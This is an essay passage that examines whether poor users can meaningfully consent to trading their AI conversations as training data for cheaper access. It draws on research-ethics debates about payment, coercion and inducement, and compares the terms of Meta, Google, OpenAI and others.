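# Paying for AI access with training data: is the consent of poor users meaningful?

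## Consent, payment and poverty: the ideas needed from research ethics

Under pay-with-data pricing, an AI provider charges customers less, or nothing, on condition that it may train future models on their conversations. Medical research ethicists have argued for decades about a similar bargain, in which a sponsor offers money or treatment to people who join a trial, and the people most likely to accept are often poor. Most of the vocabulary for judging pay-with-data pricing comes from that debate.

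Meta sells its Muse Spark model at two prices. Customers who pay the standard rate keep their conversations out of training. Customers on the discounted "contributor" tier get the same version of the model, but Meta may use their prompts and the model's replies to train later ones. They pay less than a tenth of the standard rate, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Siegler's *If You're Not Paying for the Tokens*. When a customer who could easily afford the standard rate chooses the discount, the choice looks like any other trade, but it is harder to say what a customer's agreement shows when he could not afford the standard rate.

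Companies price this kind of use by the token, which is a word or part of a word. They charge for the tokens the model takes in and the tokens it produces, usually at a higher rate for the second. A long working session can use hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a small difference in the rate soon adds up to a significant amount for someone on a low income.

A language model is a very large set of numbers that determine what text it produces in response to its input. To train it, engineers run examples through the model while a computer gradually adjusts the numbers so that the output moves closer to the examples or to answers that people preferred. A conversation can serve both purposes. It shows what people ask and how they phrase it, and it often contains signs of whether an answer worked, since users give thanks, rephrase the question or discard the suggested code. Records of which answers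 people liked are called preference data. Models sometimes memorise passages and reproduce them, although training does not store conversations as documents.

### The four parts of consent

Informed consent is permission freely given by a competent person who has been told the relevant facts and understands them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, doctors and researchers cannot legitimately do certain things to a person without it, even things that would help.

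Competence, which bioethicists also call capacity, is the ability to understand the information and use it to make a decision. An unconscious patient lacks this ability. Poverty does not remove it, and nobody in the debate about paying poor participants seriously claims that it does.

Researchers are responsible for disclosure. *Why 'understanding' of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research* (2020) lists what they should tell participants about: the nature and purpose of the study, its risks, its possible benefits, and the alternatives. There is less agreement on how much detail to give. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes a professional standard (whatever people in the field customarily mention), a reasonable person standard (whatever a reasonable patient would find pertinent) and an individual standard (whatever this particular patient would find pertinent). The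 choice would make a practical difference to an AI company. A user who asks a chatbot about her immigration status has reasons to want facts about data handling that a user asking for recipes lacks, and only the individual standard takes account of those reasons.

Disclosure does not guarantee understanding. Even after a plain explanation in their own language, trial participants often fail to grasp that they may receive a placebo (a dummy treatment), or that the trial exists to produce knowledge and may not benefit their own health. As a result, they tend to overestimate the benefits and underestimate the risks, which bioethicists call the therapeutic misconception. Bioethicists disagree about whether consent is valid without understanding. Some think that a person who has not understood has not authorised anything, while others think it is enough that the researchers gave her a fair opportunity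 to understand. The second view makes it much easier to defend consent to terms of service that most people never read, provided that the terms offer such an opportunity.

Voluntariness is the free choice itself, and most of the trouble over payment and poverty concerns this part.

### Coercion, inducement and exploitation

Coercion means getting agreement by threatening to make someone worse off than they are entitled to be. A doctor coerces a patient if he tells her that her ordinary care will stop unless she joins his study. Offering her something she had no prior claim to is not coercion on this definition, however badly she needs it. People in medicine use the word more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if a patient fears her care will suffer, even though her doctor has said nothing of the kind, many people would still regard her consent as involuntary because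 of the doctor's power over her.

Undue inducement is an offer so attractive that it leads someone to misjudge a serious risk. In infection studies, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or learn how the illness develops. One such study in Kenya paid volunteers up to about 500 US dollars for an inpatient stay (Jamrozik and Selgelid, 2020, *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings*). The payment would be an undue inducement if it led a volunteer to give too little weight to the danger of the infection, but its size alone does not show that it did.

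A rival definition leaves risk out of it. Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, describe an offer that is irresistible to someone who does not want to take part. Their example is a person who distrusts the research institution and enrols anyway because she finds the money too hard to turn down. She may have judged the risks perfectly well. What troubles them is that the money, and not her own view of the matter, has decided it. (They record a further use of the term, for payments that tempt people to hide a medical condition that would have excluded them.)

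Unjust inducement is payment that attracts the poor more than others and so shifts the burdens onto them. Al and colleagues give the example of healthy volunteers who take part in one paid drug trial after another. Studies find that these volunteers come mainly from economically disadvantaged groups, while richer people stand to benefit from the same drugs. This pattern would remain even if every volunteer had weighed the risks correctly and chosen freely. *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making* (2024) notes that the worry about undue inducement would arise even in a world with no inequality, whereas the worry about attracting the poor could not.

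Exploitation is taking unfair advantage of someone, and it can happen even when that person agrees and gains. *Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study* (2022) gives the example of "ethics dumping", where sponsors choose to run a study in a poor area because a small payment will attract people who have few other sources of cash. The payment leaves the volunteers better off, but the sponsor has used their poverty to keep it low.

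Someone worried about undue inducement will want the payment lowered, while someone worried about exploitation will usually want it raised. Both can be right about the same offer, because a sum that is trivial to a sponsor can be enormous to a volunteer. Al and colleagues try to ease this conflict by separating three kinds of payment. Reimbursement covers expenses such as bus fares, compensation makes up for time and inconvenience, and an incentive exists only to get people to join. In their view, underpayment can be exploitative only where compensation is due, because nobody has a claim to an incentive. They admit that the categories blur in practice. A data discount is hard to place because it could be compensation for giving up control of one's conversations or just an incentive to sign up.

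None of these definitions is generally accepted. Ngo, Kim and Chiong (2021), in *Evidence for the Ethics of Incentivizing Clinical Trial Enrollment?*, note that bioethicists disagree on what counts as undue inducement or as an unjust distribution of burdens. Part of the reason is a dispute that began in the 1990s over trials in poor countries.

### The HIV trials of the 1990s

In 1994 a trial in the United States and France showed that the drug zidovudine (AZT) could prevent about two thirds of HIV transmissions from mother to baby. The treatment began as early as the fourteenth week of pregnancy, required a drip during labour and six weeks of doses for the newborn, and cost about 800 dollars. Most poor countries could not provide it, so researchers looked for cheaper and simpler treatments, and many tested them against a placebo. According to the public health scholar Ronald Bayer, the World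 Health Organization had advised that placebo trials were the best way to get quick and valid results.

In 1997 the American consumer group Public Citizen wrote to the US health secretary to demand an end to trials in which some or all of the women went without a proven treatment. Its *Letter Concerning Funding of Unethical Trials* counted 15 such trials and estimated that 1,504 babies would catch HIV as a result. That estimate assumes that none of the unproven treatments worked; the estimate for the placebo groups alone was 714. The letter compared the trials to the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left poor Black men with untreated syphilis for decades to see how the disease progressed.

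The US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, in *Ethical Issues in International Research* (2001), summarised the reply. Women in these countries ordinarily received no treatment, so a placebo left them no worse off. A placebo trial also needed fewer women and less time. A country that could never afford the full American treatment would have learned little from a comparison with it, but its government could supply a cheap treatment if it worked.

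The short course of AZT did work. *Administration of Zidovudine During Late Pregnancy and Delivery* (1998), from CDC, the US public health agency, reported that among the 397 women enrolled in Bangkok, the estimated risk of transmission was 9.2 per cent with the short course and 18.6 per cent with a placebo. The course cost about 50 dollars. CDC also had an argument for using a placebo. Untreated women at the same hospitals had passed on the virus at a rate of 24.2 per cent a few years earlier, so researchers who relied on old records could have mistaken a useless drug for a helpful one. But Harvard researchers were running another trial in Thailand that gave AZT to every woman, which suggests that the critics' alternative was at least feasible there.

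The women in Bangkok had given written consent, but Public Citizen argued that no consent process could make it right to withhold an effective treatment. This objection is about fairness, and it would stand even if every woman had fully understood what she was agreeing to. Public Citizen also asserted in passing that the lack of treatment outside the trials "coerces" women to enrol. Under the definition above, this is not coercion unless the women were already entitled to AZT from the sponsors. Much of the dispute is about whether they were. The women lost nothing by joining compared with what local clinics offered, but those on placebo lost a great deal compared with what the sponsors could have given them.

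### How far AI users resemble trial participants

A company that offers a discount in exchange for data is in roughly the same position as the sponsors of those trials. It is far richer than the people who find the discount hardest to refuse, and the data it takes from them mostly benefits its shareholders and later customers, including those who paid to keep their own conversations out of training.

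Genetic research is a closer parallel to paying for AI access with data than drug trials are, because participants mostly provide information. *Valid Consent for Genomic Epidemiology in Developing Countries* (2007) warns that consent may not be voluntary if joining a study is the only way to get medical care, and advises researchers to make clear that care does not depend on taking part. Pay-with-data pricing, by contrast, makes the low price depend on sharing data. Access to a chatbot is not equivalent to access to a doctor, though for some users the difference may be smaller than it seems.

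The comparison with clinical trials is weakest on physical risk. Al and colleagues defend stricter standards of consent for trials than for ordinary jobs, arguing that trials intervene in people's bodies or lives and that medicine depends on public trust. Sharing conversations in exchange for cheaper AI access carries no comparable physical risk. The risks lie in what a conversation reveals and where it might resurface, and they vary enormously with what the user typed. US rules let review boards waive consent for some research that carries no more than minimal risk. A programmer's routine questions about a spreadsheet might well meet that test, but it is not obvious that a teenager's account of abuse at home would.

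The user also wants the product for its own sake and gets it at once, whereas a woman in Bangkok had an even chance of getting a placebo. That favours the AI bargain, but other differences count against it. The Bangkok trial had a protocol, a written plan that fixed the question, the number of women and when the study would end. When its results came in, CDC stopped enrolling women in the placebo group of a sister trial in Côte d'Ivoire. Permission to train "future Meta models" has no comparable end point. A few hundred women signed forms at two hospitals, while an AI company may have millions of users, far too many for anyone to check what each has understood.

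Committees in Thailand and at CDC approved the Bangkok trial before it began, and a separate board monitored it. US research rules mainly cover studies that the government funds or that the Food and Drug Administration regulates, so a company that trains a model on its own customers' conversations usually won't need a committee's approval. In a trial, the committee is supposed to reject unreasonable risks before anyone sees a consent form. AI users often have to screen out those risks themselves when they decide whether to consent. It is debatable how much protection a committee would add, since most of the HIV trials that Public Citizen condemned had passed ethical review.

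## How AI companies trade lower prices for training data

Someone who lets an AI company train on her conversations is trading privacy for a lower price only if paying more would have kept those conversations out of training. Many cheap or free services don't offer that trade, because the companies behind them also train on paying customers' conversations.

AI companies use four main arrangements:

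| Arrangement | Example | Would paying more keep conversations out of training? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit data discount | Meta's contributor tier | Yes, on the standard tier |
| Free tier with compulsory training | Google's unpaid Gemini API in most of the world | Yes, on the paid service |
| Opt-out default | Personal ChatGPT plans, free and paid | No, but switching off a setting would |
| Promotional free access | A free year of ChatGPT Go in India | No, but the same setting is available |

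Only an explicit discount and a free tier with compulsory training make users pay to keep their data out of training. Under an opt-out default, the company trains on conversations unless the user switches this off. A user who knows about the setting can do so at no charge. Promotional free access gives away a normally paid product and usually leaves its training settings unchanged.

### What Meta's discount is worth

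Meta introduced the contributor tier with Muse Spark 1.2 on 5 August 2026. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, called the tier "a huge discount". The model's standard price was about the same as that of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, while contributors paid less than OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper model. Meta released version 1.3 in September at the same rates (Meta, *Muse Spark 1.3*). OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, still listed the contributor tier at those prices in early December.

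| | Standard tier | Contributor tier |
|---|---|---|
| Input, per million tokens | $1.25 | $0.10 |
| Output, per million tokens | $4.25 | $0.20 |
| Cached input, per million tokens | $0.15 | $0.002 |
| Requests per minute | 3,000 | 100 |
| Tokens per minute | 4 million | 3 million |

Suppose that a programmer in a low-income country builds an app that answers farmers' questions about crops and livestock. (She is invented, but the prices are real.) Her app handles 1,000 conversations a month, and each uses on average 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. That makes 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens. Her monthly bill would be:

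- Standard tier: 10 × $1.25 + 1 × $4.25 = $16.75
- Contributor tier: 10 × $0.10 + 1 × $0.20 = $1.20

The data discount is therefore $15.55 a month, or 93 per cent of the standard bill. It comes to about 1.6 cents per conversation.

Caching could make her bill much lower on either tier. When an app repeatedly sends the same text, such as a long set of instructions, Meta stores its work on that text and charges much less for it, at the cached input price in the table. OpenRouter's customers pay on average less than one cent per million input tokens on the contributor tier, which is what they would pay if about 93 per cent of their input were cached. At that proportion, the programmer's bill would be $6.52 on the standard tier and $0.29 on the contributor tier. The discount would be larger as a percentage but would fall to $6.23 in cash, from $15.55 with no caching. Her app might not reach that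 proportion, since every farmer asks something different.

She could also keep the farmers' conversations out of training by using OpenAI's API, since OpenAI does not train on API customers' data by default. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one company's software send requests to another company's model.) At the prices Willison quotes, the same work on GPT-5.6 Luna would cost $3.20 a month, only $2.00 more than the contributor tier, if Luna were good enough for the job. Meta has since released a cheaper model of its own, Muse Ember. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (2026), it costs $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output on all but very long requests, which would bring her bill to $1.50. Whether Meta may train on her use of Ember depends on whether it classes the model as standard or discounted.

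Contributors can also make fewer requests a minute. *Day 0 support*, a guide from LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to many models, lists limits of 100 requests a minute for contributors and 3,000 for other customers. These limits apply to a whole team, so a developer cannot avoid them by creating more access keys. The limits on tokens are much closer together, so the contributor tier suits a few very large requests better than many small ones, as Adi (2026) points out in *Meta Muse Spark 1.1 pricing*. A thousand conversations a month would stay far below the request limit, but an app that thousands of farmers opened on the morning of a locust warning might well exceed it.

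### What contributors agree to

Meta's terms of 5 August 2026 allow it to use contributors' conversations to train future models and to evaluate and improve its products and services. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, compared them with the previous version, dated 8 July. In July, Meta divided its services into paid and unpaid, and promised not to train on anything from the paid ones. In August, it divided them into standard and discounted and kept the promise only for standard services, so a customer can now pay Meta and also supply training data.

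Before training on a contributor's content, Meta takes steps meant to separate it from her account. It may skip those steps when it uses the content for evaluation or for safety, quality and policy reviews. In August Meta added a warning that models trained on the content might still give other people similar or identical output. This improves disclosure, at least for a developer who reads the terms, because she can learn of a risk that remains even after her name is removed. The section of the terms containing the permission remains in force after she closes her account.

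The standard tier is not completely confidential either. Meta keeps customers' content for as long as it needs it for purposes such as security and policy review, and may use it to improve the systems that protect its products.

Contributors must not submit sensitive, confidential or personal information. The programmer with the farm app would find this rule hard to follow. A farmer who asks about a failed crop may mention his debts, the name of his village or a sick child, and the app will pass all of it to Meta unless the programmer has built a filter that catches it. If personal information gets through, she has broken the terms. The ban probably keeps some company secrets out of Meta's training data, since a business knows which of its documents are confidential, but it is much less likely to keep out personal details that users type into an app.

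Meta also does not let her exclude particular conversations from training while using the contributor tier. Her only option is to send those conversations to the standard tier, which is easy because she just has to change the model name in her code. She could let farmers choose which tier to use, but if a tenth of the conversations moved to the standard tier, her bill would rise from $1.20 to about $2.76.

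Meta also bars developers from using the contributor tier for end users in certain jurisdictions, which it lists in a separate geographic policy. It does not receive end users' locations, so developers must find out where their users are, what the law there requires and which tier to use. To comply, the programmer might have to collect location data that her app does not otherwise use. She must also publish a privacy policy in which she accurately tells the farmers what information she collects and how she uses and shares it. Even finding out where Meta's API is on sale can be difficult. Adi, who checked in October, found a promise of "expanded global access" but no list of countries.

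The two tiers also differ in legal protection, which the price table does not show. If another company sues a standard-tier customer because the model's output infringes its copyright, Meta will in many cases cover the damages, but it does not promise this to contributors. Customers on both tiers must cover Meta's costs if somebody sues over what they submitted or, in most cases, over the apps they built. In exchange for the discount, a contributor therefore provides her data and also takes on some legal risk that Meta would otherwise have carried. That risk may matter more to a programmer with no lawyer than having her data used for training.

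A new customer might end up under the contributor terms without choosing them. Meta gives each new account $20 in free credits, according to Adi, and unless Meta says otherwise, it treats any use paid for with promotional credits as discounted use. Those credits would cover the programmer's first month at standard rates, with $3.25 left over. She could pick the standard model, believing that this kept her users' conversations out of training, when Meta could still train on them until the credits ran out.

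Meta has revised the terms several times since August. ConductAtlas' *Meta may use Content to provide Services* records that in September the company limited the service to commercial use, apart from personal use it expressly allows through a subscription, and banned reselling access without its written permission. On 2 October it added terms for customers who use its models through an authorised cloud platform. The section on discounted services does not apply to these customers, and Meta says it neither receives their conversations nor trains on them.

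### Who takes the discount

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said in September that a "meaningful double digit" percentage of coders were choosing the contributor tier, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). That could mean anything from 10 per cent upwards, and Wang has a reason to present the tier as popular. The figure also does not show who these coders are. The worry about poverty would be much weaker if they were mostly hobbyists in rich countries who had nothing to hide, and somewhat stronger if they were mostly developers who could not pay the standard rate.

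Richer customers may avoid the contributor tier. InternetUA's *Дані користувачів замість повної оплати* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage, cites Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan as saying that large companies deliberately choose more expensive plans to protect their data. He thinks Meta's pricing may push businesses to decide more carefully which data is confidential and which they can share. If he is right, the tier's training data will come disproportionately from people with small budgets and from work that nobody minds sharing. These cases are very different ethically, but we can't distinguish them by price alone.

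Meta wants the data because records of people working with AI agents are valuable for training better ones. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing the errors. The same report quotes Mario Zechner, who develops an open coding tool called Pi. He says coding agents improved so much in 2025 because Anthropic stored Claude Code sessions by default and trained on them. Zechner is an outsider, and other causes surely contributed, but his account would explain why a company might give up more than nine tenths of its price to get such records. Earlier in 2026, Meta tried to collect similar material by monitoring how its own employees used their computers, but it suspended the programme in June after criticism.

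Meta presents the contributor tier as a way to lower the barrier to entry for developers building prototypes and running experiments. The terms are fairly easy to follow for a prototype that only its developer uses. They become harder to follow when the prototype becomes a working service and its developer still cannot afford the standard rate. Because Meta sells the tier to developers, most poor people will encounter it only as users of an app like the farm adviser, where the programmer gets the $15.55 and the farmers, who supply most of the conversations, have no say.

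### Free tiers with compulsory training

Google made a similar bargain before Meta did, but it lets developers use its Gemini models through an API for free, up to a limit. Under its 2025 terms, Google could use whatever they submitted on the free service, and the model's replies, to improve its products and its machine learning. Human reviewers might read the material after Google separated it from the developer's account. Google told developers not to submit sensitive, confidential or personal information, in almost the same words that Meta later used. Developers who objected to training had to move to the paid service, where Google did not use prompts or replies to improve its products.

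Google applied the data terms of its paid service to developers in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom, even when they paid nothing. A programmer in Lisbon could therefore experiment for free without their data being used for training, while a programmer in Lagos had to pay for the same protection. This weakens the argument that a free tier can exist only if its users supply data, but does not refute it, because Google might have been able to afford the exception only while it covered a small part of the world. The exception was also limited, because a developer who offered an app to people in those countries had to use the paid service for it.

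The difference depends on legal protection rather than income. Developers in Switzerland, one of the richest countries in the world, got for free what developers in far poorer countries had to pay for.

Mistral, a French AI company, had a similar arrangement, according to press reports in early 2025. Users of its chatbot, Le Chat, could opt out of training only if they subscribed, for about 15 dollars a month. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, received a complaint about this. European law gives people a right to object to some uses of their personal data, and a company must normally act on the objection free of charge. A company that lets only subscribers opt out is in effect charging for that right. Mistral's later help pages described a training setting that free users could also switch off. Once free users can opt out without paying, their ability to refuse no longer depends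 on money, though Mistral still trains on their conversations by default.

### Defaults that apply at every price

Most chatbot users have never seen a lower price offered in exchange for their data. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The material could include health information and uploaded files. Four of the six also appeared to train on children's chats. These findings are uncertain because the researchers relied on published documents, which often left out important details, and could not observe what the companies actually did with the data.

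These defaults are often the same for free and paid users. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking people on its personal plans whether it could train on their chats, with the setting already on for everyone from free users to subscribers paying $200 a month. OpenAI also used one default for the free and paid personal versions of ChatGPT. A poor user of such a service gives up no more privacy than a rich one, so she isn't giving up her data because she can't afford to pay. Her consent may still be defective, but probably because she never noticed the setting, which rich users also miss.

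Users who opt out of training can lose features even if they aren't charged money. In 2025, the activity setting in Google's Gemini app also controlled whether chats were used for training, and people who switched it off lost their saved chat history. The loss is the same for everyone, but it may matter more to somebody who relies on the app for schoolwork or for running a small business.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not normally train on business customers' conversations unless those customers agree. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, for instance, a customer can turn on a "Development Partner Mode", which allows Anthropic to train on what the customer submits. An individual could buy a business plan to get the safer default, but she would have little reason to, because a free switch on her personal plan does much the same thing. The difference in defaults still matters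 in practice because many people never change a setting, and individuals, unlike business customers, have to act to be protected.

### Free subscriptions in India

The largest offers of free AI access to reach people on modest incomes have been in India. In July 2025 Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, and the phone company Airtel gave Airtel's roughly 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, a subscription priced at about 17,000 rupees. That October Google and Reliance Jio, another phone company, announced 18 free months of Google's AI Pro plan for customers on eligible 5G plans, starting with people aged 18 to 25. On 4 November OpenAI began offering a free year of ChatGPT Go, which normally cost 399 rupees a month in India.

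These nationwide offers differ from the contributor tier because the companies did not make the free subscription conditional on training. Someone who accepted a free year of ChatGPT Go could switch training off and keep the subscription, and paying the 399 rupees did not change the default. Perplexity and Google also let individual users opt out. The offers probably still brought the companies many conversations in Indian languages and about Indian life, because they attracted so many users and most people leave defaults alone. So the companies may have gained data by giving away access, even though they offered no user a lower price for agreeing to supply it.

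It is harder to say what the recipients gave up for the free subscription itself. A company that gives away a year of service hopes that some users will come to depend on it and start paying. The first free years from Perplexity ran out in July 2026 and the first from OpenAI in November, while the earliest Jio subscriptions last until about the end of April 2027. A user who cannot afford to continue can use the free version, which has weaker features and the same training default. If she never changed that setting, the company may already have trained on a year of her conversations.

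Advertising adds a second way to make money from people who pay little. In early 2026 OpenAI began testing adverts in the United States on the free version of ChatGPT and on Go, but not on its more expensive plans. Subscribers to those plans were paying partly to avoid adverts, but not to avoid training, since the default training setting was the same on all personal plans.

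## Does a large discount distort judgment?

The programmer who runs the farm app would save $15.55 a month, or 93 per cent of her bill, by letting Meta train on the farmers' conversations. A saving that large might lead her to take the risks less seriously. Bioethicists have argued for more than forty years about whether money has this effect on people who join clinical trials, and researchers have recently begun to test the question with real payments.

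### Emanuel's four conditions

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel has a demanding definition of undue inducement. In 2005 he and two colleagues listed four conditions, as Talukder (2011) reports in *Ethics in Health Care*, and all of them must hold:

1. Someone offers a person something valuable in return for doing something.
2. The offer is so excessive that the person cannot resist it in the circumstances.
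3. The offer leads the person to exercise poor judgment in an important decision.
4. That poor judgment creates a high enough chance of serious harm to the person's own interests.

Emanuel relies mainly on the requirement of serious harm. In *Ending Concerns about Undue Inducement* (2004), he claimed that a trial which meets the ordinary ethical requirements cannot create an undue inducement. A review committee must reject any trial with unreasonable risks. The US National Institutes of Health, in guidance that Wertheimer quotes in *Coercion and Undue Inducement in Research*, tells committees not to count payment as a benefit that offsets those risks. Any trial they approve should therefore be reasonable to join without pay. A volunteer may be so pleased with the fee that she hardly reads the consent form, but if the committee has done its job, her carelessness is unlikely to lead to serious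 harm.

*When Does the Amount We Pay Research Participants Become "Undue Influence"?* (Williams and Walter, 2015) applies this reasoning to an invented asthma trial that pays volunteers up to $250. Most of the volunteers are poor and some are homeless, and a member of the committee worries that the money has drawn them in. Williams and Walter answer that the main risk comes from blood tests, so the payment cannot be undue influence, however attractive it is. They think her real concern is fairness, and they suggest that she could raise the payment to about $400, which would also attract richer people.

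Committees sometimes miss a danger, as in 2006, when a company paid volunteers £2,000 each to test a drug called TGN1412 in London and six of them suffered catastrophic organ failure. According to Al and colleagues, Emanuel attributes such cases to failures of the system that should protect volunteers, not to undue inducement. He may be right about where the blame lies, but that doesn't help a volunteer who accepted the money because she assumed somebody had checked the risks. Wertheimer, who discusses the London trial, is more cautious. He thinks undue inducement is probably rare where committees are diligent, but that nobody can dismiss it completely.

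### Payments that tempt people to hide things

Christine Grady, another bioethicist, warned in 2001 that large payments can "distort judgment and push people toward deception", in a passage that Anomaly and Savulescu (2019) quote in *Compensation for cures*. She objected to large sums that researchers offer simply to entice volunteers, outbid other studies or make up for risk. Ruth Macklin had raised similar worries in 1981. According to Williams and Walter, she considered a payment undue if it encouraged volunteers to lie about themselves or drew people into risky studies they would otherwise have avoided. She also thought a payment might be undue if researchers could have recruited people for less. That last test is hard to reconcile with the worry about exploitation, because it would count a generous payment as undue.

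Anomaly and Savulescu reply that researchers should be free to pay any amount once the right protections are in place. They imagine a trial with a 10 per cent chance of death that few people will join for $10,000. They doubt that any expert could tell whether another $5,000 would stop a particular volunteer from thinking clearly, and they expect that committee members who tried to tell would substitute their own judgment for hers. To deal with volunteers who lie, they would use blood tests and registries of trial volunteers instead of lower payments. But they concede that large payments can have objectionable consequences without the right background rules, which makes their argument harder to use in defence of AI discounts.

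The contributor tier creates a temptation like the one Macklin described. A developer who secretly ignores Meta's bans on personal information and on end users in certain jurisdictions keeps the whole discount. Meta does not receive end users' locations, so it has no obvious check comparable to the blood test in a drug trial. A developer who breaks these rules mostly exposes the people who use her app, whereas a volunteer who lies in a drug trial mostly endangers himself and the quality of the results.

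### Offers that unwilling people cannot resist

Emanuel's definition requires an offer that the person cannot resist, poor judgment, and serious harm. Al and colleagues propose a rival definition that requires only an unwilling person and an irresistible offer. *Improving Ethical Review of Research Involving Incentives for Health Promotion* describes much the same worry, that someone may want the incentive so strongly that he knowingly acts against deeply held values.

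This person is hard to distinguish from somebody who simply wants the money. Al and colleagues borrow the philosopher John Christman's test of whether she would feel alienated from her decision if she reflected on how she came to make it. Some reluctance is not enough, since many people go to work reluctantly. Researchers cannot observe alienation directly, so Al and colleagues suggest checking whether more people regret joining, or drop out, when the payment is larger. Until there is better evidence, they propose limiting incentives to 100 euros, not counting expenses and compensation.

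Wertheimer weakens Al and colleagues' case by pointing out that joining a trial can be against someone's better judgment if we ignore the payment but in line with it if we count the payment. Most paid work is like this. A patient who distrusts a hospital but decides that $500 is worth an unpleasant week may have found a good reason to go. Al and colleagues answer that trials need stricter standards than ordinary jobs, but their argument depends largely on the fact that trials involve the body, so it is harder to apply to AI training. Some private conversations may deserve similar protection, but a request to fix a spreadsheet formula probably does not.

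Still, the account by Al and colleagues describes some AI customers better than Emanuel's does. A novelist might believe that AI companies had no right to train on her books, but need a model for her paid work. She cannot afford the standard tier, so she reluctantly signs up as a contributor. She has correctly judged that the risks are small, but she objects to helping Meta. If she would disown the decision on reflection, Al and colleagues would have reason to call the discount undue, while Emanuel would not. A provider could look for people like her by counting how many contributors move to the standard tier when their income rises, although some would move for the higher request limits.

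### Two trials that varied the payment

Halpern, Volpp and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation*, tested the effect of money on people deciding whether to join real trials. They worked with two American trials that were already recruiting. One compared ways of helping people with major depression to stop smoking, and the other tried to get hospital patients walking. Halpern and colleagues randomly assigned 654 people in the first trial and 642 in the second to different payments. These are the shares who agreed to join:

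| | No payment | Smaller payment | Larger payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking trial | 21.8% | 35.9% ($200) | 47.1% ($500) |
| Walking trial | 45.4% | 48.1% ($100) | 43.0% ($300) |

Money more than doubled enrolment in the smoking trial and made no clear difference in the walking trial. Every incentive that works changes some decisions, so higher enrolment is not evidence of undue inducement. Halpern and colleagues therefore asked people to rate the risk of the trial on a ten-point scale. People who see more risk would normally be less willing to join. If $500 made people disregard risk, their risk ratings should have less effect on whether they joined. Halpern and colleagues also tested for unjust inducement by checking whether money had a stronger effect on people with lower incomes. They found no evidence of undue or unjust inducement in either trial.

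Halpern and colleagues chose in advance the largest effect they would tolerate, which statisticians call a non-inferiority margin, and tested whether they could rule out anything larger, because no experiment can prove that an effect is exactly zero. They set the margin at an interaction odds ratio of 2.0, which Ngo and colleagues illustrate with an example. Suppose that without payment, 40 per cent of people enrol when they see little risk but only 25 per cent when they see a lot. The odds of enrolling fall from 2 to 3 to 1 to 3, so they halve. With payment, 40 per cent enrol however much risk they see, so the odds do not change. The odds ratio for perceived risk is therefore one half without payment and 1 with it, and dividing the second by the first gives the interaction odds ratio of 2.0.

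That result would count as undue inducement. If enrolment without payment had fallen to 26 per cent instead of 25, it would not have counted, even though the money would still have removed all influence of perceived risk. Ngo and colleagues conclude that the margin is an ethical choice about how much distortion to accept, which data alone cannot settle. The upper confidence limits that Halpern and colleagues reported were all below 2.0: 1.15 and 0.99 for undue inducement, and 1.21 and 1.26 for unjust inducement.

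Ngo and colleagues also point out that Halpern and colleagues used their own definition of undue inducement. Halpern's team tested whether perceived risk still influenced people's decisions, while other experts worry that money changes how people perceive the risk. The trials' secondary results partly address this worry, since they showed no significant effect of payment on how risky people thought the trial was, how long they spent on the risk sections of the consent form or how well they understood the trial. Even Al and colleagues, who want to limit payments for other reasons, accept that the evidence counts against distorted risk perception.

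The walking trial is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because money barely affected people's decisions and so had little chance to distort them. Most of the reassurance comes from the smoking trial. Both trials also tested fairly safe treatments. Hitsman, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2021) that money might affect people differently when they are considering something riskier, such as a cancer treatment. This matters less for AI discounts, since sharing most conversations carries little risk. A more important difference from AI discounts is that the trials had passed ethical review and gave patients consent forms that set out the risks.

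### Poorer volunteers

Evidence from the United States may not apply to much poorer people. *Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study* reports interviews with 37 Kenyans who had let doctors infect them with malaria for about 20 dollars a day. The money was one of their main reasons for joining. Many people were very anxious while waiting for their screening results, and some were visibly disappointed when they did not qualify.

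Researchers paid the same amount in earlier phases of the programme and at first struggled to recruit local residents, apparently because people doubted that the study was safe and wanted to see what happened to those who went first. Interest grew later, at the same rate of pay. So the money did not make the offer irresistible or keep people from seeing the danger, at least at the start. The research institution's reputation also reassured volunteers, as did the fact that others had reviewed the study. AI customers may trust a well-known company in the same way, although no independent committee has checked its offer.

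American evidence does not support the common assumption that payment mainly attracts poor patients. Williams and Walter cite a nationally representative sample in which the poorest and richest groups asked for similar sums to join a hypothetical low-risk trial. According to Al and colleagues, researchers who offered £100 in five real trials found the strongest effect among people on middle incomes. Healthy volunteers, who have no treatment to gain, do tend to be poor. AI customers are more like patients, since they want the product as well as the money.

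In *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials* (June 2026), Benson, Patel and colleagues reanalysed data from the smoking and walking trials. They found that payment was associated with a smaller enrolment gap between Black and White patients, and suggested that money may ease barriers that Black patients face more often. This was a secondary analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main results. Someone worried about unjust inducement might dislike the finding, since it could mean that money works best on people with fewer advantages. Whether that is good depends on whether taking part is mainly a burden or an opportunity. Free help to stop smoking is plausibly an opportunity, but supplying training data looks more like a burden, unless later models serve the contributors better as a result.

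### Thirty dollars to eat insects

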